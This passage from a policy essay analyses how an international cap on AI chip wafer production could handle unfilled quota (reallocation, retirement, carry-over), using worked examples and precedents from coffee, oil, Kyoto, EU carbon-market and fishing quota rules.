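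Under the 1983 rule, B doesn't report its shortfall, and no one makes the missing wafers. The next year's total rises by 60,000, and A and C divide the increase in proportion to their quotas, so A gets about 54,500. B keeps its 120,000, but A's share rises from 80 to 80.6 percent. If B recovered, this rule would also take world output 6 percent over the annual cap. A regulator that refused to exceed the cap would have to shrink every ordinary quota to fit the extra 60,000, which would leave A with about 806,500 wafers and B with 112,800.

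Under permanent loss, the unused half of B's quota goes to A and C. A's share rises from 80 to about 85.5 percent and stays there. If B fixes its process a few months later, it will have the machines to make 120,000 wafers but a quota of only 60,000.

Now suppose B has a second bad year and again makes only 60,000.

| Rule | World output in the second bad year | A's quota in year three | B's quota in year three | C's quota in year three |
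|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reallocation | 940,000 | 800,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| Coffee's 1976 rule | 1,000,000 | 776,600 | 143,400 | 80,000 |
| Coffee's 1983 rule, shortfall not declared | 1,000,000 | 854,500 | 120,000 | 85,500 |
| Permanent loss | 1,000,000 | 854,500 | 60,000 | 85,500 |

The payback under the 1976 rule does not help a producer whose production problems continue. B's quota for the second year is 138,000 wafers, so its shortfall grows to 78,000. A takes over that shortfall too and makes 860,000 wafers, the same number as in the first year. B's quota then rises again, and would level off at about 145,700 if the bad years continued, but the higher quota does not increase B's output.

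Under permanent loss, B loses no more quota in the second year, because its 60,000 wafers now fill its quota. But if B's process got worse and it made only 30,000, it would lose half its quota again, leaving A with 88.2 percent of the cap and B with 3 percent.

### How a later reset could undo a temporary rule

A one-year transfer protects B only if governments ignore the transfer when they set later quotas. Suppose they used the 1976 rule in the bad year, then reset every baseline to that year's actual output. A made 860,000 wafers, B 60,000 and C 80,000, so the new shares would be 86, 6 and 8 percent. B would be no better off than under permanent loss, and C would be slightly worse off.

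To return the shares to 80, 12 and 8 percent, the agreement would have to leave out the wafers A made with borrowed quota and also credit B with the 60,000 wafers of quota it lent. If the agreement only left out A's extra wafers, the count would be 800,000 for A, 60,000 for B and 80,000 for C, for a total of 940,000, and A's share would barely fall, to 85.1 percent.

The coffee treaties had a less exact way of protecting exporters from a temporary drop in exports. In the text of the 1976 agreement published by the United Nations, if quotas returned in 1978/79 or later, a country's basic quota depended on the higher of its average exports to members in four years around 1970 and its average in 1976/77 and 1977/78. A country that had recently done badly could therefore use the older figure. In the chip example, A would use its 860,000, B its old 120,000 and C its 80,000. A's share would rise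 only to 81.1 percent and B's would fall to 11.3 percent.

Either kind of protection needs a time limit. Otherwise B could keep collecting credit for a process that never works, much as the Philippines has kept its share of the American sugar quota without shipping any sugar.

### The case for letting the incumbent have it

Customers have the strongest claim to reallocation because they would suffer from B's failure despite having no part in it. At the yield used earlier for a good process with large dies, 60,000 wafers would produce about 1.7 million working AI dies. If nobody made them, hospitals, universities and companies would go without computing capacity that the parties to the agreement had already judged acceptable.

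Oil buyers benefited from the Saudi response in 1990 and 1991. Before the war, analysts thought Saudi Arabia could sustain only about 7 million barrels a day, but it averaged more than 8 million in 1991. Beck puts that year's average world price at $17.82 a barrel, 16.5 percent below 1990. The price would surely have been higher if Saudi Arabia had stayed within its old quota to protect Iraq's and Kuwait's shares.

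Reallocation can also be defended as fair. TSMC is the largest foundry mainly because its processes work and customers trust its dates. Samsung and Intel have repeatedly fallen behind despite many years, large budgets and government support. If an agreement left their quotas untouched after every failure, investors would be paying for permission to make chips rather than the ability to make them. Managers would be under less pressure to fix the process, and a more capable newcomer might have no quota to buy or claim.

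The argument works better for lending quota than for moving it permanently. A one-year transfer gets customers their chips and pays TSMC for making them. A permanent transfer also penalizes the producer that fell short, based on only a year or two of results. Intel's 18A and Samsung's Taylor fab both looked hopeless not long before they improved. Defending a permanent transfer this way also treats the cap as an ordinary market, where a company that recovers can win back its customers by offering a better price. Under a cap, the company would need a government's permission to make the extra chips.

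### What a second and third supplier are worth

A second supplier is partly insurance against losing the first. In the example, suppose a quota cut leads B to close the half of its factory it can no longer use. If an earthquake or a blockade later stops A for a year, B and C can together make about 145,500 wafers, instead of the 200,000 they could have made without the cut.

A rough calculation shows when it would be worth retiring a shortfall to avoid this. Suppose that leaving 60,000 wafers unmade for a year pushes enough customers towards B to keep it at full size for the next twenty years. If A has a 2 percent chance of shutting down in any year, the expected benefit is

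$$20 \times 0.02 \times 54{,}500 = 21{,}800$$

wafers. That is a poor return on 60,000, unless a wafer in a shutdown year is worth almost three times as much as a wafer in a normal one. With four-fifths of world output gone, it easily could be. All these numbers are invented, though, and the least certain is the assumption that one year of scarcity would save B at all.

Competition may matter more than disasters. A customer that can credibly threaten to use Samsung or Intel can bargain with TSMC over price and delivery. That threat is weak now because TSMC's rivals have low yields and little capacity. It would disappear if their quotas were too small for a large order. Quotas would also remove most of the usual check on a dominant producer, because no rival could expand without taking quota from another producer.

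The agreement would depend on TSMC too. If almost all legal production were in Taiwan and at TSMC's plants abroad, Taiwan could demand changes to the rules by threatening to leave. But fewer producers would be easier to inspect. A government that cared only about enforcing the cap might be happy with one large, well-monitored foundry, though it would have to weigh easier inspection against the danger of relying on that foundry.

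### What governments would accept

The governments funding TSMC's rivals would probably let those companies lend quota for a year but resist a permanent loss. The United States holds about a tenth of Intel's shares and has promised Samsung a large grant for its plant in Taylor, Texas. By the spring of 2025, Japan had committed roughly 1.7 trillion yen (more than $11 billion) to Rapidus. A rule that moved quota from these companies to TSMC after one bad year would reduce the value of these public investments.

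The United States might be more flexible than the others because it has also subsidised TSMC's fabs in Arizona, with a grant of up to $6.6 billion. If Intel fell short, Washington might accept a transfer to TSMC as long as the chips came from Arizona. Japan has subsidised a TSMC plant in Kumamoto, but it was not built to replace Rapidus at 2 nm. South Korea has no domestic replacement for Samsung. An agreement that assigned quotas to countries could let a government choose a replacement on its own territory before offering the shortfall abroad, but this would mostly help the United States.

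A government's attitude to reallocation would also depend on whether it expected its producers to have spare capacity. Montero-Mora and Badia-Miró report that in the 1986 coffee dispute, Colombia accepted quotas based on what each country could export, but Brazil, whose crop was damaged, did not.

Everyone already expects TSMC to be the producer with idle machines, and so to gain from reallocation. Rules are often harder to agree on when people know who will gain from them, so the other governments would want safeguards in the text before they signed. Angola left OPEC in a dispute over 70,000 barrels a day, which suggests these governments might also leave if the safeguards failed.

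### Safeguards for smaller producers

If a transfer expires automatically after one year, the incumbent has to ask for more, whereas under an open-ended transfer the weaker producer has to ask for its quota back. Saudi Arabia's temporary share lasted because its partners had to persuade it to accept a smaller one. Automatic expiry, combined with the credit for lent quota described above, would give B its full quota back on a known date.

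It would not give B its customers back. Moving a design to another foundry takes about two years or more, so a company that switched from B to A during the bad year would probably stay with A for at least one generation of chips. The agreement could reduce this loss of customers by letting A use borrowed quota only for designs it already makes, but then B's stranded customers would have no chips from anyone.

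Coffee's 30 percent payback modestly helps a producer that recovers quickly and has more machines than its normal quota requires. In the example, B needs capacity for 138,000 wafers to use all of it. A full payback would require capacity for 180,000, which a producer whose process has just failed is unlikely to have. The payback would be more useful if B could claim it at any time in the next three or four years, because B could wait until its yield had settled. However, A would then have to plan for a repayment without knowing when B would claim it.

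**A ceiling on the largest share.** If the agreement froze A at 80 percent, the missing wafers in the example would go unmade, because nobody else could make them that year. A limit on temporary growth would be less wasteful. For example, the agreement could let A exceed its baseline by 5 percent, which would cover 40,000 of the 60,000 wafers and leave 20,000 open to B, C or a newcomer. It could also limit A's average share over five years, so that A could cover one bad year in full but not a permanent failure.

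Capping a country's votes might matter as much as capping its production. In the coffee agreements, exporters and importers voted as separate groups, and no country could hold more than 40 percent of its group's votes. If votes in a chip agreement followed output and had no cap, Taiwan could decide most reallocations alone.

A reserve for smaller producers keeps room for them but can leave quota unused when they all struggle at once. The 1976 coffee agreement partly addressed this problem. It let exporters that started below 100,000 bags increase their quotas each year by 10 percent of the initial quota, and those that started between 100,000 and 400,000 bags by 5 percent. By the end of July, each country told the Council how much coffee it expected to have for the next year, and that amount became its quota if it was within the limit.

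The small exporter had a guaranteed right to expand without holding a large quota it couldn't fill. Rapidus could have a similar right. The agreement might let it make up to 20,000 wafers in its first year and 20,000 more each following year, but set its actual quota according to what it declared each summer. Other producers could plan to use the rest. Rapidus might still declare too much, so the agreement would need some penalty for large errors, and TSMC would need to know that its extra quota could shrink as Rapidus grew.

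The 1983 agreement also prevented a successful small exporter from holding on to the reserve. Under the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1986), any member of the small-exporter group could ask for its own regular quota, and the group's 4.2 percent reserve would then shrink in proportion. Intel might reasonably start in a protected group and leave it after several good years.

Smaller producers could also pool their quotas. Both coffee agreements let countries form a group with a single combined quota, so one member could cover another's shortage before it counted as a shortfall. Samsung and Intel could do this without asking TSMC or the regulator, although competition authorities would want to check that their discussions didn't go beyond quotas.

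A regulator could auction a one-year right to make the missing chips. TSMC would usually win, because it would have idle machines and make the most profit on each wafer. An auction would therefore do little to stop concentration, though it would at least make the incumbent pay for its gain.

Giving the money to the producer that fell short would also encourage early declarations. Suppose A pays B 60 percent of the profit B would normally make on each wafer. Leaving aside any harm to its reputation, B should then declare whenever its chance of making the wafers is below 60 percent, twice the threshold under coffee's payback. B could also use the money to help repair its process. But B might find renting out its quota every year easier than running a fab, so the payments would have to stop after a few years.

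The bigger difficulty is that an auction needs at least two serious bidders. If only TSMC has spare machines, it can offer almost nothing and still win. The regulator would have to set a minimum price, and would need a good estimate of TSMC's profits to do it.

Reserving some of the quota for smaller bidders can work if they have the money and can use what they buy. In a 2017 auction of frequencies that television stations had given up, the US Federal Communications Commission reserved some for phone companies that held little low-frequency spectrum, which kept AT&T and Verizon from bidding on that part in most large markets. T-Mobile spent about $8 billion, more than any other bidder, and soon began using the frequencies. But T-Mobile could install equipment within months, whereas a small foundry without idle machines would need years to build the capacity to use its quota.

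## Should unfilled quota be reallocated at all?

Coffee and oil quotas existed to manage prices, so a shortfall hurt buyers and helped sellers who still had supply. A cap on AI chips would exist to limit computing power. If Samsung made 60,000 fewer wafers than its quota allowed, nobody would have broken the agreement, and the world would have less computing power. Reallocating the 60,000 wafers to TSMC would bring output back up to the cap, while retiring the unused quota, or cancelling it, would keep output below the cap.

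The main argument for retiring unfilled quota is that the cap would probably be too high. Nobody knows how many AI chips are safe, so governments would settle the number by bargaining, and each would defend its own producers. Retiring a shortfall removes a little of the excess without another negotiation. It is also simple to run, since the regulator doesn't have to decide who gets the leftover quota, and it gives the incumbent no extra production.

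A foundry's yield has nothing to do with how many chips are safe. If the cap were 1 million wafers and producers fell 6 percent short, retiring the unfilled quota would hold output to 940,000. In a year when every process worked, output would be 1 million. Governments that wanted 940,000 could set the cap there and reallocate any shortfall, which would give them roughly that number every year. Retiring quota makes most sense if governments can't agree on the lower cap.

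Retiring unfilled quota would also raise prices, by about 13 percent in the earlier example of a 6 percent shortfall. Countries that buy AI chips but don't make them would pay more and get nothing in return, so they would have less reason to stay in the agreement. The struggling producer's government would lose the ability to lend, sell or save the unused quota.

A producer could gain from a rival's failure whether the unfilled quota is reallocated or retired. In the same example, the dominant producer earned even more when its rival's missing chips went unmade than when it made them itself. Both rules therefore give it some motive to block a rival's supplies or sabotage the rival's fab, and retiring the quota may strengthen that motive.

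The effect on sanctions is less clear. Iran fought reallocation in 2018, when American sanctions were about to cut its oil exports and Saudi oil could make up some of the loss for buyers. If Washington cut off a Chinese foundry's spare parts, reallocation would shield American chip buyers from most of the cost. Retiring the unfilled quota would make them pay more, which might deter Washington unless it thought slowing a rival was worth the higher prices.

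An agreement could weaken these motives by letting a producer save any quota it could not fill because of another party's deliberate act. This rule would be easy to apply to sanctions, which are public, but much harder with a contaminated chemical.

### Kyoto's unused allowances

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, is the closest precedent because it also capped something governments wanted less of. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Each country received allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and could sell unused ones or carry them into the next period.

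Russia and Ukraine received allowances equal to their 1990 emissions. Their economies had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, so their emissions were already far below that level when negotiators agreed the limits. Both were bound to have a surplus, which critics called "hot air", without doing anything to reduce emissions.

Selling surplus emissions allowances could raise total emissions without breaching the overall limit. Suppose two countries each have allowances for 100 tonnes. One emits 60 tonnes whatever happens, and the other would emit 110 if it could. Without trade, the second country has to cut its emissions to 100 tonnes, and the total is 160. If it buys allowances for ten more tonnes from the first, it can emit 110, and the total is 170. Reallocating unfilled chip quota raises total production in the same way, because another producer uses quota that would have gone unused.

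By late 2012, the Kyoto surplus had reached 13.1 billion tonnes, against estimated demand of only 11.5 million, according to the market research firm Point Carbon (2012). *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss 2013) attributed 5.8 billion tonnes to Russia, 2.6 billion to Ukraine and 0.8 billion to Poland. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* warned that if countries used the whole surplus, they could meet their targets on paper until 2026 without further effort.

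Countries sold only a small part of the surplus directly. In 2009, for example, Japan agreed to buy 30 million allowances from Ukraine, about 1 percent of Ukraine's eventual surplus. The total is uncertain because, as Point Carbon noted, many deals were confidential. Prices show how little demand there was. According to Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, the price of an allowance fell from 13 euros in 2008 to less than half a euro in 2012.

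More of the surplus reached buyers indirectly, through joint implementation. Under this scheme, a project that cut emissions in Russia or Ukraine could earn credits for sale abroad, and the host country gave up one allowance for each credit. A country with billions of spare allowances lost nothing by approving a project that cut no emissions. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2015 that such credits might have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

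Reallocation would probably add more to chip output than the Kyoto example suggests. Most of Kyoto's surplus had no buyer, but AI chips are scarce, so a foundry with idle machines would probably use nearly all the quota it received.

### How the Doha amendment restricted the surplus

Governments met in Doha in 2012 to set rules for Kyoto's second period, 2013–2020. Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto’s Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)* (2012) describes how Russia, Ukraine and Poland threatened to block any decision that would eliminate the surplus. The compromise, set out in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), the UN climate body's official record, let countries keep their old allowances but limited what they could do with them:

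- A country could use its own old surplus only if its new emissions exceeded its new allowances.
- It could buy other countries' old surplus only up to 2 percent of its first-period allowances.
- Only countries with new targets could trade, which excluded Russia.

A separate clause in the amendment limited new surpluses by moving any new allowances above eight times a country's average annual emissions in 2008–2010 into a cancellation account. Ukraine's new target would have given it 706.5 million allowances a year, but it had emitted only about 390 million tonnes a year, so it stood to lose about 2.5 billion allowances over the eight-year period. Kollmuss put the total cancellation at 3.6 billion.

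Ukraine added a footnote to its target rejecting any cancellation of, or limit on, what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property". Kazakhstan, which stood to lose about 700 million allowances, wrote to the UN within two months to ask what the clause meant (UNFCCC, *Request from Kazakhstan for clarification of the text of Article 3*, 2013).

The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2023), Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had still not accepted it by August 2023. Those three countries accounted for 98 percent of the cancellations Kollmuss expected, so the clause had little to cancel among the countries that did accept it.

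Before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, PBL, a Dutch environmental research agency, warned that ignoring the surplus would undermine any future agreement, but that cancelling it against Russia's will might make Russia leave. Russia announced in December 2010, two years before Doha, that it would not take a new target, so the Doha rules can't have driven it out. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus are better evidence for the warning, since Kollmuss reports that all three threatened to withdraw over the cancellation clause.

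The countries that stayed had little need for the old surplus. They aimed to cut emissions by at least 18 percent from 1990 levels, according to UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*, and EnviroNews Nigeria's *Emission reductions under Kyoto Protocol pave way for increased ambition* reports an average cut of 22 percent. Africa Eco News' *COP30* (2025) notes that there was also no third period to carry leftover allowances into.

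The chip equivalent of hot air would be a generous quota for a fab that hasn't yet produced at scale, perhaps granted to win a government's signature. If Japan accepted the agreement partly because Rapidus got a large quota, it might well see retirement as taking back part of the deal. Retirement would be easier to justify if the agreement stated from the start, before anyone had a surplus to protect, that unused quota lapses at the end of the year.

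### Cancellation in the EU carbon market

The EU has cancelled unused allowances in its carbon market on a large scale without driving out the companies that hold them. Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. By the end of 2012, the market had a surplus of 1.75 billion allowances, which kept the price too low to encourage much investment in cleaner technology.

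The EU responded by creating a reserve, which began operating in 2019. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) explains the formula. When more than 833 million allowances are in circulation, the EU auctions fewer and puts the difference in the reserve. When fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it auctions an extra 100 million from the reserve. Since 2023, it has also cancelled any allowances the reserve holds above a threshold, currently 400 million.

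In 2025, for instance, the reserve started with 400 million allowances and took in 269.7 million more. The EU cancelled that amount in January 2026, which Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026) rounds to 270 million, after cancelling 270.5 million the year before. The European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026) puts total cancellations since 2023 at 3.2 billion, about three times the 1.02 billion allowances still in circulation at the end of 2025.

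In April 2026, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances so that the EU could release them if they became scarce after the mid-2030s. Carbon Market Watch wanted to keep cancelling them because the market still had far too many. The conservative ECR Group in the European Parliament objected that cancellation would raise costs for industry.

In October, negotiators agreed on a compromise that would keep cancellation but raise the threshold to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, as Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records.

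By the Commission's figures, the reserve should hold about 647 million allowances at the end of 2026. The old rule would cancel 247 million of them the following January, but the new threshold would prevent that if it took effect in time.

Cancellation was easier to accept in the EU than under Kyoto partly because the EU doesn't take allowances from companies. A factory that emits less than expected keeps its spare allowances. The EU instead withholds new ones from future auctions, so governments lose some auction income and all buyers pay a higher price. A chip regulator could similarly let a struggling foundry keep its baseline and trim everyone's quotas when unused quota has piled up for several years.

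The regulator could also copy the threshold by holding a limited amount of unused quota in reserve for an emergency and retiring the rest. The reserve would help only if some producer had idle machines during the emergency. The regulator would face the most pressure to stop retiring quota when chips were expensive, much as high energy prices were behind the Commission's proposal.

### Carry-over and bursts of output

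Carry-over delays chips instead of cancelling them, but it can push a later year's output above the cap. In the earlier example, the cap is 1 million wafers a year, and the quotas are 800,000 for A, 120,000 for B and 80,000 for C. If B makes only 60,000 wafers in each of the first two years and nobody makes up the difference, world output is 940,000 each year, and B carries 120,000 wafers of unused quota into the third year.

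In the third year, B's process works and a second fab opens, giving B enough machines to make 240,000 wafers. If B uses all its saved quota, world output reaches 1.12 million, 12 percent above the yearly cap. The three-year total is exactly 3 million, so the world never has more chips than the original plan allowed, but for one year they arrive faster than planned.

Agreements usually limit carry-over with a percentage, an expiry date or a discount. The table shows what each would allow in the third year.

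| Limit on carry-over | B's maximum output | World output |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 240,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 10% of B's annual quota | 132,000 | 1,012,000 |
| Saved quota expires after one year | 180,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Saved quota loses half its value | 180,000 | 1,060,000 |

The expiry date works only if the agreement specifies which quota a producer uses first. The table assumes that B's second-year wafers count against its second-year quota, so the quota saved from the first year expires. If B could count them against the older quota instead, nothing would expire, and it could still make 240,000 wafers in the third year.

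A discount can also account for technical progress. If a wafer made in the third year carried 1.5 times the computing capacity of the wafers B failed to make, 120,000 saved wafers would provide as much capacity as 180,000 of the older ones. Cutting the saved quota by a third would cancel out the gain.

Carry-over is riskier if the agreement also reallocates the shortfall. If A made B's missing 60,000 wafers in both bad years and B still kept the saved quota, the three-year total would be 3.12 million, because A and B would both use the same quota. The 1976 coffee rule avoided this by taking the payback from the exporters that had used the shortfall, whereas the 1983 rule added undeclared shortfalls to the next year's total. In fishing, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1890* (2024) guards against a similar problem by barring countries from using two carry-over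 rules for the same fish stock.

The limit on carrying over unused quota can also vary with the risk, as it has in fishing. The Associated Press reported that fishermen in the north-eastern United States could carry over up to 10 percent of their uncaught quota for bottom-dwelling fish such as haddock and flounder. For cod in the Gulf of Maine, the limit was 2 percent, because the stock was in poor condition and a larger carry-over risked overfishing.

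Fishery regulators have a reason to let fishermen save unused quota that doesn't apply to chips. EDF, an American environmental group, points out that catching less one year usually raises the sustainable catch the next. Making fewer chips one year doesn't make later chips safer. EDF also argues that letting fishermen save quota prevents a rush to fill it at the end of the season. That argument does apply to chips, since a foundry that couldn't save quota might scrap wafers or sell weak dies in December.

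Large carry-overs are controversial even for fish. When the European fishing industry asked to raise its carry-over limit from 10 to 25 percent during the pandemic, ClientEarth (2020), an environmental law group, objected that the extra catch would come on top of the next year's catch limit.

### Safety limit or planned supply?

If the cap is a safety limit that output must never exceed, carry-over is a bigger problem than reallocation. Reallocation can only bring output up to the limit, while carry-over can push it over in any year when a producer recovers and the others fill their quotas. The agreement could still let B use saved quota to cover another producer's shortfall.

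Retiring unfilled quota requires the stronger assumption that every chip adds some danger, even below the cap. A government that believes this has good reason to retire shortfalls, but also to push for a lower cap.

If the cap is a planned level of supply, unfilled quota leaves approved users without chips. Reallocating it is then the natural response, and carrying it over is a reasonable fallback when no other producer has idle machines. The quota plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues is closer to this kind of cap, since it is modeled on the American system that sets drug production according to expected legitimate use.

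MIRI's draft treaty has elements of both. Preventing a breakout calls for a firm ceiling, but replacing ageing chips calls for a dependable supply.

An agreement could serve both purposes by setting a planned output and a higher safety limit. Suppose governments plan for 1 million wafers a year but judge that up to 1.05 million is safe. The regulator could reallocate shortfalls up to the planned output and allow carry-over up to the safety limit. If A and C filled their quotas, B could use its 120,000 saved wafers over three years, at 50,000, 50,000 and 20,000, without taking world output past the limit.
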